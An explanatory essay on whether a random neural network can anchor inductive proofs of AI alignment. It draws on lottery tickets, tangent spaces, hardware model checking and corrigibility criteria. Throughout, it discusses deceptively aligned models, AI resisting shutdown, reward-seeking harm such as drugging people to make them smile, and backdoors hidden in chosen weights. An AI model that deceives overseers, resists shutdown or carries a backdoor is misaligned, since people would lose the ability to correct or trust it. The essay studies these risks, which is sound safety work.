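Later results on larger networks did not fit the original hypothesis. Frankle and Carbin found that they had to return the weights to their values from 1 to 7 percent of the way through training, instead of to their random starting values. A ticket found this way belongs to an early checkpoint, not to the random network. Work on image recognition suggested that the later values are needed because a ticket reaches full accuracy only once the network is stable, meaning that training it twice with the data in a different order leads to closely connected solutions. Small networks trained on MNIST are stable from the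 start, but ResNet-50, a much larger network, becomes stable only after some training on the ImageNet photo collection.

*Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021) restored some support for the original version by showing that, with a more stable training method, even large networks could be reset to their initial random weights. But it also concluded that nobody could have found the existing tickets without first training the full network. The choice of which weights to keep therefore carries information from that training, so the ticket's success is hard to attribute entirely to the random start.

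Other experiments suggest that a winning ticket's advantage is quite general. Zhou and colleagues (2019) replaced every positive starting weight in a ticket with 1 and every negative one with −1, and the ticket still trained well. Morcos and colleagues (2019) found that a ticket identified with one dataset and one optimizer also trained well with others. Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted a ticket to a deeper or shallower network of the same family by copying or dropping layers. A property that persists through these changes is probably something like ease of training rather than a solution to a particular task, so it gives little reason to expect a ready-made strategy for deceiving engineers.

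A network's starting weights can affect what it learns. *Subliminal Learning, the Lottery-Ticket Hypothesis, and Mode Connectivity* discusses how a model can pass on a trait, such as liking owls, through seemingly unrelated data, but only to a model with the same initialization.

### Subnetworks that work without training

A stronger version of the hypothesis holds that some subnetworks perform well without any training of their weights. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a survey, describes how Zhou and colleagues found such subnetworks. They trained a network and noted which weights ended up large and kept their original sign. They then set all the other weights in the original random network to zero. This pattern of kept and removed weights is called a mask. The masked but untrained network identified up to 86 percent of MNIST digits and 41 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a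 set of small photographs in ten categories, compared with 10 percent for guessing on either dataset.

Zhou and colleagues then optimized the mask directly while leaving the weights unchanged, which raised the scores to 95.3 and 65.4 percent. Both are far above chance but not very good. According to *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a simple linear classifier gets about 88 percent on MNIST, and a well-trained image network gets 99.8 percent.

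Ramanujan and colleagues improved the search for masks and closed much of this gap. They found that a random Wide ResNet-50 contained an untrained subnetwork that matched a smaller trained network, ResNet-34, on ImageNet. They conjectured that any random network with enough surplus weights contains an untrained subnetwork about as accurate as the trained network.

Mathematicians soon proved versions of this. Malach and colleagues (2020) showed that pruning can make a random network approximate any target network of width d and depth l, if the random network is twice as deep and wider by a factor of order d⁴l². For a target 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, d⁴l² is 10¹⁴, so the theorem had little practical meaning. Pensia and colleagues reduced the factor to order log(dl), which is about 9 in the same example, ignoring constants.

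The smaller factor is possible because even a few random numbers can be combined in many ways. Suppose the target network needs a weight of 0.3704, and the random network has 20 random numbers to use in its place. Pruning can keep any of about a million (2²⁰) subsets of these numbers, and at least one subset will very probably add up to almost exactly 0.3704. Repeating this for every weight in the target reproduces the whole network.

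Diffenderfer and Kailkhura (2021) went further with their multi-prize lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large enough random network contains several subnetworks that match a trained network without any training, and that these still work when each weight can take only two values. Researchers at Google Brain searched for network designs that would solve a task whatever the weights were. Some of their networks worked whether every weight was set to 1, 2 or 10. Because the weights in such a network are all the same, the solution has to come from the pattern of connections rather than the starting weights.

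The theorems apply to every target network of a given size. If T′ can train a network into a deceptive agent, then a moderately larger random network contains a close approximation of that agent, which seems to be what Demski's argument requires. The same random network also contains approximations of honest agents, chess players and weather models.

### What "contains" can mean

A long string of random letters contains messages in the same sense, because anyone can produce a chosen message by deleting the other letters. With 26 equally likely letters, the next letter of the message turns up after 26 letters on average, so 26,000 random letters are about enough for a message of 1,000. The same string can yield a death threat or a wedding speech, depending on which letters are deleted. But specifying which 1,000 of the 26,000 letters to keep takes about 6,100 bits, and a message of 1,000 random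 letters holds only about 4,700 bits, so all of the information in the message can come from the choice of deletions.

A mask works the same way. Choosing whether to keep or remove each of n weights can supply up to n bits. If the mask keeps a fraction p of the weights, the limit is about nH(p), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For a network the size of LeNet-300-100, a mask that keeps half the weights can hold about 266,000 bits. The correct labels for all 60,000 MNIST training images take up about 199,000 bits, so the mask could store every label. Even a mask that keeps 3.6 percent of the weights can hold about 60,000 bits. These are upper limits, and a successful mask may use far less, but they make it reasonable to treat masking as a form of training, as Zhou and colleagues suggested.

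The random network in these experiments may therefore contain the subnetwork only in the sense that someone could extract it. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this objection in 2021 with the example of a dog detector. The subnetwork's neurons respond to dogs in particular only after the mask has removed the other connections. Before that, what they compute has little to do with dogs, so nothing would lead ordinary gradient descent to strengthen them for recognizing dogs.

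Wentworth thought it implausible that a random network would have a neuron that already responds to dogs, because there are too many possible functions. With just 10 yes-or-no inputs there are 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no functions, or roughly 10³⁰⁸, and no network has enough neurons to cover more than a minute fraction of them. A dog detector is less arbitrary than most functions, but Wentworth doubted that this would make it likely enough to appear by chance.

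We should expect a random network to contain very simple detectors, such as edge detectors, but nothing as elaborate as a plan to mislead engineers. A filter that looks at a 3 × 3 patch of an image has nine weights, and it responds to vertical edges if its left column is negative and its right column positive, or the reverse. If the weights are random, their signs match one of these two patterns in about one filter in 32, so a layer of 64 filters has an 87 percent chance of including at least one edge detector. If a mechanism instead needed 1,000 weights to have particular signs, the chance for any one candidate would be about 10⁻³⁰¹.

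Demski questioned whether a single neuron was the right standard, because gradient descent could easily find a useful signal carried jointly by several neurons. Another participant pointed out that each connection belongs to many subnetworks, some useful and some not, and that its gradient reflects their net contribution. A subnetwork might therefore benefit from training before any single neuron visibly performed its function.

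A possible example is the induction circuit, which lets a transformer language model continue a repeated sequence. It needs one part to keep track of the previous token and another to use this to find what followed the current token last time. Each part lowers the loss only if the other exists, so it is puzzling that gradient descent builds either. According to *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggested that a random network may contain rough versions of such parts. For instance, a part that attends equally to all earlier tokens would make the second part slightly useful, and training could then improve both. Nanda stressed that other explanations are possible.

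If this is how circuits form, a random network contains slightly useful fragments that training shapes into something that works. Some of these could be fragments that a deceptive model would later use, but an honest model would use them too, since keeping track of the previous token is useful to both. This is consistent with Hubinger's reply to the lottery ticket worry, that a deceptive subnetwork is improbable at initialization even if its basic structure is present.

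*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* reports Daniel Filan's proposal for a more direct test of the lottery ticket conjecture. The test would compare two sets of subnetworks in the same random network, one found by training the network and then rewinding the weights, and the other by searching for masks without training the weights. If the two methods picked out nearly the same subnetworks, that would be strong evidence that training finds what is already there, because such a match would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

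### Tickets in the tangent space

Wentworth rejected the idea of ready-made dog detectors, but he proposed another version of the hypothesis that suits Demski's argument better. In this version, a ticket is a small change to all the weights at once, rather than a subnetwork.

Let f(x, θ) be the output of a network with weights θ on an input x. If the weights start at θ₀ and training changes them by a small amount Δθ, then

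f(x, θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · ∇_θ f(x, θ₀).

The last term multiplies each weight's change by how sensitive the output is to that weight, then adds up the results. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by two weights, 2 and 3, so its output is 6x. Raising both weights by 0.1 gives exactly 6.51x. The approximation gives 6x + 0.3x + 0.2x, or 6.5x.

The functions this formula can produce, one for each choice of Δθ, make up the parameter tangent space of the random network. Wentworth drew on research showing that the weights of very large networks change only slightly in training, so the formula should remain accurate throughout. Training then amounts to solving a set of linear equations for Δθ, one for each training example. A large network has more weights than equations, so many solutions fit the data perfectly. Citing Mingard and colleagues (2020), Wentworth concluded that gradient descent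 in effect picks one of these solutions at random.

On this account, the random draw of θ₀ fixes the set of tickets before training starts. If T′ can produce a model that behaves well on T and badly elsewhere, that model is one of the tickets. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* quotes a reader who argued that if training discards every ticket that fits the data imperfectly and picks randomly from the rest, then a deceptive agent that fits the data is as likely to be picked as any other remaining ticket. The reader expected deceptive agents that fit the data to outnumber aligned ones, and therefore expected deception.

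Another participant answered that a rock "contains" many deceptive agents in the same sense, since a rock viewed as an enormous mixture of computations would surely include some that implement one. The claim is slightly less empty for the tangent space, because gradient descent can efficiently reach any point in it when the equations call for it. But the training data still supply the information, because they determine Δθ, which has one number for every weight in the network. Saying that the random network already contained the resulting model is a little like saying that a pair of axes contains every straight line.

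The linear picture also casts doubt on the fourth step of Demski's argument. With squared error as the loss, plain gradient descent on the linear approximation converges to the perfect solution closest to the starting weights. Suppose T′ requires the same outputs as T on T's examples, plus some bad outputs on other inputs. Every solution to T′ then also solves T, so the closest solution to T′, the malign one, is at least as far from the start as the closest solution to T, and strictly farther unless the two are identical. Training on T would reach the malign solution only if the closest solution to T already gave the bad outputs on those other inputs.

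This calculation means that the existence of T′ gives no reason to expect the particular bad behaviour that T′ teaches, even on the theory in which the malign ticket is most clearly available from the start. The closest solution could still be unsafe, because it might generalize badly in some way that nobody designed.

The theory itself has also become less plausible. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy suggested testing it by finding the best point in the tangent space of a random network and comparing its performance with that of ordinary training. In the comments on *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, one reader mentioned research in which the linear approximation performed substantially worse than ordinary training, even for simple networks. Another commenter doubted that it applies to recent large language models. Networks that move well away from the linear approximation can develop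 features that it doesn't contain, which makes training look more like building something new than finding something already there.

### Replies in the discussion

Some readers partly accepted Demski's argument. One suggestion was that a deceptive ticket might exist from the start, but benign ones might outnumber it, so that the network as a whole behaves well. Demski thought this could be a good way to address the base case, if the mathematics worked out for the particular safety scheme. The idea wouldn't help a scheme that assumes there is no deception at all.

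The effect of training is easy to calculate for a true ensemble, in which each hypothesis has a weight that rises or falls according to how well it predicts. Suppose that deceptive hypotheses begin with a millionth of the total weight. If they predict the training data as well as the benign ones, their share stays at a millionth however long training lasts. If they predict each token better by 0.001 nats, their weight relative to the benign ones grows by a factor of e^0.001 per token, and the two weights are equal after about 13,800 tokens. A disadvantage of the same size would shrink their relative weight at the same rate. The reply is therefore sound only if deceptive hypotheses have no advantage in training, because even a small advantage can overcome a large initial majority of benign ones.

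This also affects the claim that deceptive tickets outnumber aligned ones. Nobody has counted either kind, and a count would depend on how each ticket is weighted. For any T′ that trains a network to misbehave on an unusual input, another regime could train it to behave well on that input, and a third could train it to produce nonsense. All three may fit T equally well. Predicting which one training on T will favour requires knowing something about which solutions gradient descent tends to find, such as the simplest ones or those closest to the initialization.

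A second reply, from a reader, was that deception must be fairly competent before training favours it. The usual reason for expecting gradient descent to reinforce deception is that a deceptive model would do worse if it became slightly less deceptive. That may be true of a model that deceives well, but a model with only a trace of deception can probably lower its loss through many small changes that leave the trace unchanged or remove it. The reader compared such a model to friends who are so bad at lying that it isn't worth trying.

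If this is right, a faint deceptive tendency in a random network matters little, because it would have to become much stronger before training reinforced it. Demski agreed but added that training methods differ in how much competence they require, so anyone who relies on a basin of attraction must work out the threshold for their method. The threshold could be low where the loss includes an overseer's verdict. In Hubinger's example of clumsy deception, hiding slightly better may immediately improve the verdict.

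The third reply was that T′ might create the fault instead of finding it. The reader compared this to brainwashing. Perhaps someone could brainwash an ordinary person into becoming violent on hearing a code word, without otherwise changing their behaviour. In a sense, whatever makes this possible is already inside the person. But the "ticket" is just the ordinary person, who has not been brainwashed and so will not become violent on hearing the word.

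This seems the most damaging reply to the argument from T′. In the stop sign example, the network learns to misread stickered signs because an attacker adds mislabelled pictures. Without those pictures, nothing in the data connects a yellow sticker with a speed limit. Demski accepted that the reply agreed with the original lottery ticket hypothesis, in which a ticket still has to be trained, and that it would relieve the worry. The reply seemed to Demski less compatible with the tangent space version, in which the malign function is available before any training. For that version, the calculation about the closest solution gives a separate reason to doubt that training on T would select that function.

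The number of candidates may still matter as networks grow. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes a debate about whether larger models contain much better tickets. Adding a single weight doubles the number of subnetworks, so a network with a trillion weights has vastly more of them than LeNet-300-100. But these subnetworks overlap heavily, and most behave like many others. If the quality of tickets follows a bell curve, even a huge increase in their number improves the best one slowly. A distribution with more extreme values would produce exceptional tickets much sooner. Harder tasks also need larger subnetworks, which are rarer. A deceptive agent that understands its own training would have to be among the largest, so it would be unlikely to appear by luck.

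### Starting weights that someone chose

All of these replies hold only if the weights really were drawn at random. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who chooses the weights can hide a backdoor in them that no efficient test will reveal, so weights that look random may still contain one.

*Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a FAR.AI talk, describes a related result as a game between an attacker who inserts a backdoor and a defender who tries to detect it. If the defender's computing time is realistically limited, the attacker can win by building the backdoor with a secret key. A defender who knew the key could detect the backdoor, so the speaker recommended examining how a model is made, including its training data and its state during training, and not just the finished model.

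Engineers can apply this advice to a random initialization with little effort. The seed fixes the draw, so anyone with the seed and the initialization code can regenerate the weights and check that they match. The seed should come from a source no attacker controls, such as a public lottery held after the engineers have published their code. Otherwise an attacker could try many seeds and keep the one that suited them best.

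## The view that the random start is safe but proves nothing

Some critics think that a safe random network doesn't support the induction, even if engineers have checked the seed and training begins outside the danger zone, as Hubinger's scheme requires. They argue that a random network is harmless because it can't do anything. Training removes that reason, so the finished model has to be harmless for a different one, and examining the random network gives no information about it.

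### The vacuity argument

Let C(M) be the set of harmful acts that a model M can carry out. A typical alignment property is roughly "M refrains from every act in C(M)". For a random network M₀ that only writes text, C(M₀) is effectively empty, so the property holds because there is nothing to refrain from. "M₀ carries out every act in C(M₀)" is also true because the set is empty, so the fact that the property holds can't be a sign of restraint.

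Training might then add one harmful ability, such as writing a convincing phishing email. The induction hypothesis covers only the abilities the network had before this step, and the network had none, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect the new model to refrain from phishing. If the model does refrain, the training step must have produced the restraint along with the ability.

"Harmless" can describe a model that can't do harm or one that could but won't. A very capable model can hardly be harmless in the first sense. An induction that starts with a model that can't do harm and ends with one that won't therefore does not preserve the same property throughout.

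According to the wiki article *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, we probably don't need to worry that an AI will stop us from pressing its off switch until it knows that it has one and that pressing it would interfere with its goals. *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an article on Arbital, a site about mathematics and AI alignment, lists related facts an AI might know, such as that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer and that programmers surround it. According to that article, an AI with goals that knows these things can be expected by default to look for ways to avoid shutdown. Any network without this knowledge will not resist shutdown, and neither will a pocket calculator, so the lack of resistance is not evidence that the network is aligned.

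The closest published argument to the vacuity argument is about weak AI systems rather than random ones. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* discusses an AI that has learned a single central tendency to accept correction. It expresses doubt that anyone could test this tendency well enough to rely on it, because an AI that "seemed corrigible in its infrahuman phase" might behave in extreme ways once it became more intelligent and reconsidered the same principle. Christiano quotes the passage in *Corrigibility* and assumes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote it.

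Christiano rejects the argument. He expects corrigibility to influence how a system reasons, rather than being a principle that the system explicitly considers and might reinterpret. He grants that learned corrigibility may be unreliable. His answer may work for a weak AI that has learned some corrigible reasoning, but it doesn't apply to a random network, which has no reasoning to influence.

Arbital's *Context disaster* illustrates the worry with an AI trained to make people smile. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by performing its tasks well. As it becomes more capable, its goal stays the same, but it discovers that tickling people also works, and later that heroin would work much better. Suppose that good work produces 10 smiles, tickling 50 and heroin 1,000. A system that always picks the option with the most smiles will behave well when good work is its only option and badly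 once it has the others. Someone who watched it only in the early period would learn that it can do good work, but not why it does. The early AI at least has a goal that an inspector might find. A random network has not yet acquired one, so its harmless behavior is even less informative.

### How engineers detect vacuous passes

Engineers who verify hardware have encountered this problem. In model checking, a program examines every possible behaviour of a system and reports whether the system meets a specification. One common specification is that a grant eventually follows every request. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* points out that a system that never sends a request meets this specification vacuously.

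*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes a test for such cases. An engineer replaces part of the specification with a condition that should make it fail, then runs the model checker again. If "an impossible event follows every request" also passes, there are no requests, and the original specification passed vacuously. A random network fails this test in the same way. "Whenever it could deceive its overseer, it stays honest" and "whenever it could deceive its overseer, it does the impossible" are both true of it, because it can never deceive its overseer.

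Vacuous passes are common. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* quotes Beer and colleagues, who observed that about 20 percent of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They added that these passes always point to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs AI agents, describes the same fault in the checks that engineers write by hand for agents' work, and no automatic test for vacuity exists for these checks. For example, a check that requires every test to pass will also approve a program with no tests.

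However, Beer and colleagues were describing specifications for a system's whole behaviour, whereas a random network is only the first state of a training run. A chip has received no requests when someone switches it on, and nobody considers that a defect. Vacuity at the start is therefore not an error in itself, and the critic has to show that it causes a problem later in the proof.

### A toy model of ability and disposition

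Training can take a safe random network to a harmful state. In a toy example, a system has an integer ability from 0 to 10 and a disposition, which is none, good or bad. It does harm only if its ability is at least 5 and its disposition is bad. The random network starts at (0, none), and each training step may raise the ability by one, change the disposition, or both. Of the 33 states, only the six from (5, bad) to (10, bad) are harmful.

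"The system does no harm" is true at (0, none), but training doesn't preserve it. The state (4, bad) is harmless, but the next training step can turn it into (5, bad), which is harmful.

The property "the disposition is good" rules out harm at every level of ability, and training may preserve it, though researchers disagree about how likely that is. Christiano sees corrigibility as a basin of attraction, meaning that a system that is corrigible enough tends to become more so. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a language model that had learned not to resist modification would "very likely not" keep that behaviour if someone made it smarter than humans, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody changes it. Even if Christiano is right, the property is false at (0, none), so the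 induction can't start there.

"The disposition is not bad" is true at (0, none) and rules out harm. But training preserves it only if no step makes the disposition bad, which is what the induction was supposed to prove.

| Property | True at (0, none)? | Does training preserve it? | Does it rule out harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system does no harm | yes | no, because (4, bad) can become (5, bad) | yes |
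| The disposition is good | no | perhaps | yes |
| The disposition is not bad | yes | only if training never makes it bad | yes |
| The ability is below 5 | yes | only if training stops at 4 | yes |

The last row gives the real reason a random network is safe. An induction based on it would work if training stopped at 4. A developer who wants a more capable system has to rely on one of the two rows about disposition, and the random network's low ability does not help establish either.

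### True properties and inductive properties

Program verification distinguishes a property that is merely true of a system from one that is inductive. A property is true of a system if it holds in every state the system can reach from its starting states. An inductive property is an invariant in the sense used so far, meaning that it holds at the start and every step preserves it. *k-Step Relative Inductive Generalization* (2010) defines "inductive" so that steps must preserve the property from every state that has it, including states the system never reaches.

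*Incremental Property Directed Reachability* (2023) gives the example of two processes that share a resource and must never use it at the same time. In a correct program, this property always holds. It also holds in a state where one process is using the resource and the other is about to start, but it fails after the next step. The program is safe only because it never reaches such a state, and the property alone doesn't show why.

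Verifiers call such a state a counterexample to induction, and (4, bad) is one in the toy model. If the system can reach it, "the system does no harm" may become false. If the system can't reach it, the property may be true, but the proof needs an extra fact to exclude the state. *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (2022) explains how to add such facts. Each fact must hold in every reachable state. The facts need not be inductive individually, but they must be inductive when combined with each other and the safety property.

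In the toy model, assume that a bad disposition can persist while ability rises. To exclude harm, we have to exclude (4, bad), because it can lead to (5, bad). We then have to exclude (3, bad), because it can lead to (4, bad), and so on down to (0, bad). After these five exclusions, the 22 remaining states are exactly those in which the disposition is not bad. The missing fact is whether any step leads from one of these states to a bad one. If no step does, the proof works. If (0, none) can become (1, bad), we have to exclude (0, none) too. That is the starting state, so there is no proof, and the system can end up doing harm.

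Engineers use a similar method for physical systems. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, search for a barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state a number. In the simplest case, there are three thresholds with γ ≤ δ < η, and B has to meet three conditions:

- B is at most γ in every starting state.
- B is at least η in every unsafe state.
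- If B is at most δ before a step, it is at most δ after it.

The toy model has two natural candidates for B. One sets B equal to ability, with γ = 0, δ = 4 and η = 5, and meets the third condition only if training stops at an ability of 4. The other sets B to 1 for a bad disposition and 0 otherwise, with γ = δ = 0 and η = 1, and meets the third condition only if training never makes the disposition bad. The random network meets the first condition under both. Critics object to arguments that cite the network's low ability at the start and then rely on its disposition at the end.

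Alavi and colleagues also state a standard theorem that a system is safe exactly when such a certificate exists. So the vacuity argument can't rule out an inductive proof of alignment. If a training process stays safe, some function B certifies that it does, but finding B is hard. Alavi and colleagues certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables, but their method depends on a special ordering property of the system and on a precise definition of the unsafe states. Nobody has such a definition for a deceptive language model.

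Another way to repair a proof is to enlarge the base case. *CIll* (2026), a paper on generating invariants with language models, describes k-induction, in which each step may rely on the last k states rather than just the last one. The base case must then cover every state the system can reach within k − 1 steps.

Suppose that ability in the toy model rises by exactly one per step until it reaches 10, and that the disposition can't turn bad once ability is 5 or more. Looking back five steps is not enough to prove that the system does no harm, because it could pass harmlessly through the five states from (0, bad) to (4, bad) and then reach (5, bad). Looking back six steps is enough, because after six harmless states in a row, ability is at least 5 and the disposition is not bad, and under the assumptions both will stay true. But the base case now covers the first six states of training, including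 one in which the system is able to do harm and doesn't. That state provides evidence about disposition that the random network can't supply.

The assumption about ability also matters. If ability can stand still, the system could stay at (4, bad) for any number of steps before moving to (5, bad), so no value of k is enough.

### Trivial base cases in sound proofs

The best reply to the vacuity argument is that a sound proof can have a trivial base case, as with the sum of odd numbers. Insertion sort, a simple way to put a list in order, is a closer parallel. Given the list 5, 2, 4, 1, it treats the 5 as a sorted list of one item. It inserts 2 in front to get 2, 5, then puts 4 between them to get 2, 4, 5, and then puts 1 at the front. The invariant is that the part of the list processed so far is in order, meaning no item is larger than the next one.

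A list of one item meets this condition vacuously, because there is no next item. It also meets the condition "every item is larger than the next one." So the base case of insertion sort fails the engineers' test for vacuity, yet the proof is sound and the method sorts every list.

The proof works because each item added to the list could be out of order with the earlier ones, and the insertion step puts it in the right place. The step relies only on the earlier items being in order, which is as true of a list of one item as of a sorted list of a thousand.

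An inductive argument for alignment could work the same way if something in each training step ensured that the model would not misuse its new abilities. In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer is meant to ensure this.

The toy model shows how much this requires of the overseer. If the acceptability predicate is "the disposition is good" and the overseer always judges it correctly, the effective model space contains the 11 good states, the danger zone contains the 6 harmful ones, and the buffer zone contains the other 16, including the random network. The scheme allows the random network to be in the buffer zone, so the vacuity of the base case doesn't refute the scheme.

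But inside the buffer zone, every step must lead away from danger. If we measure distance by both ability and disposition, even a step from (0, none) to (1, none) breaks this rule, because it brings the system closer to an ability of 5. Training would have to give the system a good disposition before it could safely increase its ability. Meeting that requirement is the whole difficulty, and the random network's harmlessness doesn't help.

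### When a trivial base case does harm

A well-known false proof shows how a true and trivial base case can mislead. It uses induction on the number of horses in a group to conclude that all horses are the same colour. The base case is a group of one horse, where all the horses trivially have the same colour. Now suppose that the claim holds for every group of n horses, and line up n + 1 of them. The first n horses are a group of n, so they match, and so do the last n. The horses in the middle belong to both groups, so all n + 1 horses must be the same colour.

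The argument fails when n is 1. With two horses, one group contains only the first horse and the other only the second, so no horse is in both groups. The step is valid for every larger n, so someone who checks it for groups of 10 or 100 won't find the error.

The base case, a group of one horse, is true but too weak, because the inductive step needs a shared horse and a group of one can't provide it. Starting from two horses would make the induction valid, but the base case would then be that any two horses are the same colour, which is false.

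Insertion sort avoids this problem because its step relies only on order, which a single item already has. An alignment argument can fail in the same way as the horse proof if its step assumes the model already has some character. For example, someone might argue that a model which uses its present abilities honestly will probably use the next one honestly, because honesty is a general habit. This may be reasonable for a model with a hundred abilities, but it gives no reason to expect the first ability to be used honestly, because a random network has no habits for training to extend. As with the horses, checking the step on large models would not reveal the gap.

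### A random start that is not empty

A property can be true of random networks and still be informative about them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, is trying to find one. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, describes a search for ways to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, without assuming that the network will behave similarly on tested and untested inputs. ARC's working conjecture is that every network design has an estimator of this kind that does at least as well, averaged over random networks, as running the network on sample inputs. ARC already has one for the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of network, and it is more efficient than sampling.

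As training changes the network, the estimates will start to go wrong. ARC would treat each large error as a sign that training had added structure, and would use a description of that structure to correct the estimator. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour in the finished model and train the model to reduce it. After each step, people must still be able to estimate how the network behaves. This property concerns their knowledge of the network rather than the network's character. It isn't vacuous for random networks, because finding a good estimator takes real mathematical work and later steps build directly on it.

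Most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code in a reasonable time than from running it. If a trained network's weights could hide an algorithm that well, inspecting the finished model would fail, so ARC wants to start with the random network and follow the structure as training adds it. The second half of the plan is far less developed than the first. ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of such structure, and the post says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

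### What each step relies on

The examples suggest testing any inductive argument that begins with random weights by checking whether a later step relies on a property the random network lacks. Hubinger's buffer and oversight gradient conditions assume only that the current model is not catastrophic, so the random network is an adequate starting point as long as people do the overseeing. Those conditions may still be false, but not because the base case is trivial.

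A model can help oversee its successor only if it is able and honest enough to do so, and a system can keep itself corrigible only if it is already corrigible. A random network meets neither condition, so a step that depends on one of them can apply only from the first trained model that meets it. Someone must show by other means that this model does, and that nothing catastrophic happened earlier in training.

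## Which alignment properties a network without abilities can have

Some alignment properties only rule out certain acts, and a random network can have them by doing nothing. Others require the network to do something useful, such as reporting a fault, and a random network lacks these. Others describe a goal, and it is unclear whether they apply to a random network.

### Harmless behaviour

Random output does harm only if something turns it into a harmful act. Suppose an untrained network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens writes directly to a computer's command line, and one five-token command would erase the disk. If every token is equally likely, the chance that a given run of five tokens forms that command is about 3 in 10²⁴.

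Now suppose the developers add software that restricts the network's output to 20 valid commands, one of which deletes a database. If the network is equally likely to pick each command, it has a 40 percent chance of deleting the database within ten picks. The restriction, which would make a trained model more reliable, makes a random one more dangerous even though its weights have not changed.

Hubinger's crane is like the short list of commands, because nearly any number sent to a motor is a valid instruction. Anyone claiming that a random network is harmless therefore has to specify what the network is connected to. Engineers can usually make the claim true by not connecting the network to anything that could cause harm.

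### Deception and honesty

A random network isn't deceptively aligned, whatever it is connected to, because it has no representation of its training. It isn't deceptive in Demski's looser sense either, because it has no knowledge that could be missing from its output.

Honesty requires more than the absence of deception. An honest system says what it believes, and a random network has no beliefs. If it had to answer 100 yes-or-no factual questions, half of them with the answer yes, it would probably get about 50 wrong without lying, and an overseer who needs truthful reports would learn nothing from it.

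### Myopia

Hubinger's usual acceptability predicate is myopia. In the weakest sense, a model is myopic if it has no goals about the future, and a random network qualifies because it has no goals at all.

A more exact definition refers to rewards. An agent that values rewards over time can add them up as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward for the current step and the discount factor γ says how much later rewards count. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls an agent time-limited myopic if it gives later rewards no weight, so that γ is zero and only r₀ remains. This definition assumes that the agent is trying to maximize some such sum. A random network isn't, so it has no γ, and the definition doesn't apply.

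Hubinger also considered a more demanding account of myopia, in which a myopic model returns the answer it predicts HCH would give. HCH is a hypothetical process in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. A random network can't predict what even one person would say, so it isn't myopic in this sense.

Hubinger's scheme allows for either result, because a harmless network that isn't yet myopic can start in the buffer zone.

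A random network easily satisfies the weak reading, but that reading may not rule out deception in a capable model. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 points in the next. An agent that refuses to press it gives up reward now for reward later, as a deceptively aligned model does during training, so a safe agent in this example reliably presses the button. A random network that is equally likely to press or refuse will refuse half the time, even though it has no plan for the next episode.

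A capable agent with γ equal to zero might also refuse, for several reasons:

- It may reason that the agent in the previous episode thinks exactly as it does. If it refuses, the previous agent probably refused too and spared it the loss of 10 points. Refusing then seems to leave it 9 points better off.
- It may be unsure which episode it is in. Suppose that pressing costs 10 points to every agent after episode 1,000. The agent does better to refuse if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is one of them.
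- Its goal may simply be "do not press the button", which it can pursue without any thought for the future.

The first two reasons depend on thinking that a random network can't do. A random network therefore can't be myopic in Hubinger's sense and still deceive anyone, but a capable model perhaps can. The basic acceptability condition, that every model satisfying the predicate is harmless, is much harder to meet for capable models than for random networks.

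### Corrigibility, clause by clause

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong introduced corrigibility as a technical term in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. They list four minimum requirements for a corrigible agent, and a random network meets only some of them.

The first requirement is that the agent tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. A random network usually tolerates both but doesn't assist with either. Engineers can stop the program or overwrite the weights without resistance from the network.

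It must also not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. A random network meets this condition because it doesn't try to do anything.

Third, the agent should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the failure to the programmers. A random network does neither. If its off switch stopped working, it would keep producing noise, and someone else would have to find the fault.

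The last condition is that the agent preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. A random network creates no other systems, so it never creates an incorrigible one, but it also does nothing to preserve that ability. The optimizer produces the network's successor after one training step, and people can still correct that successor only because they control the computer.

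Soares and colleagues would probably not consider a random network a hard case. They observe that a simple agent can easily be made to shut down when someone presses a button. Problems arise only when an agent is autonomous and intelligent enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or talking its programmers out of pressing it.

Christiano's 2017 essay sets a stricter standard than the 2015 conditions. Everything it lists is a form of help, including some forms that the 2015 conditions don't mention, such as helping people make better decisions, clarify their preferences and acquire resources. A random network provides none of this help. Christiano also expects this kind of corrigibility to become easier as systems improve, because it depends on predicting what the overseer would object to. He thinks a rough model of people is enough to predict that they want the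 off button to work and don't want to hear lies, but a random network doesn't have even that.

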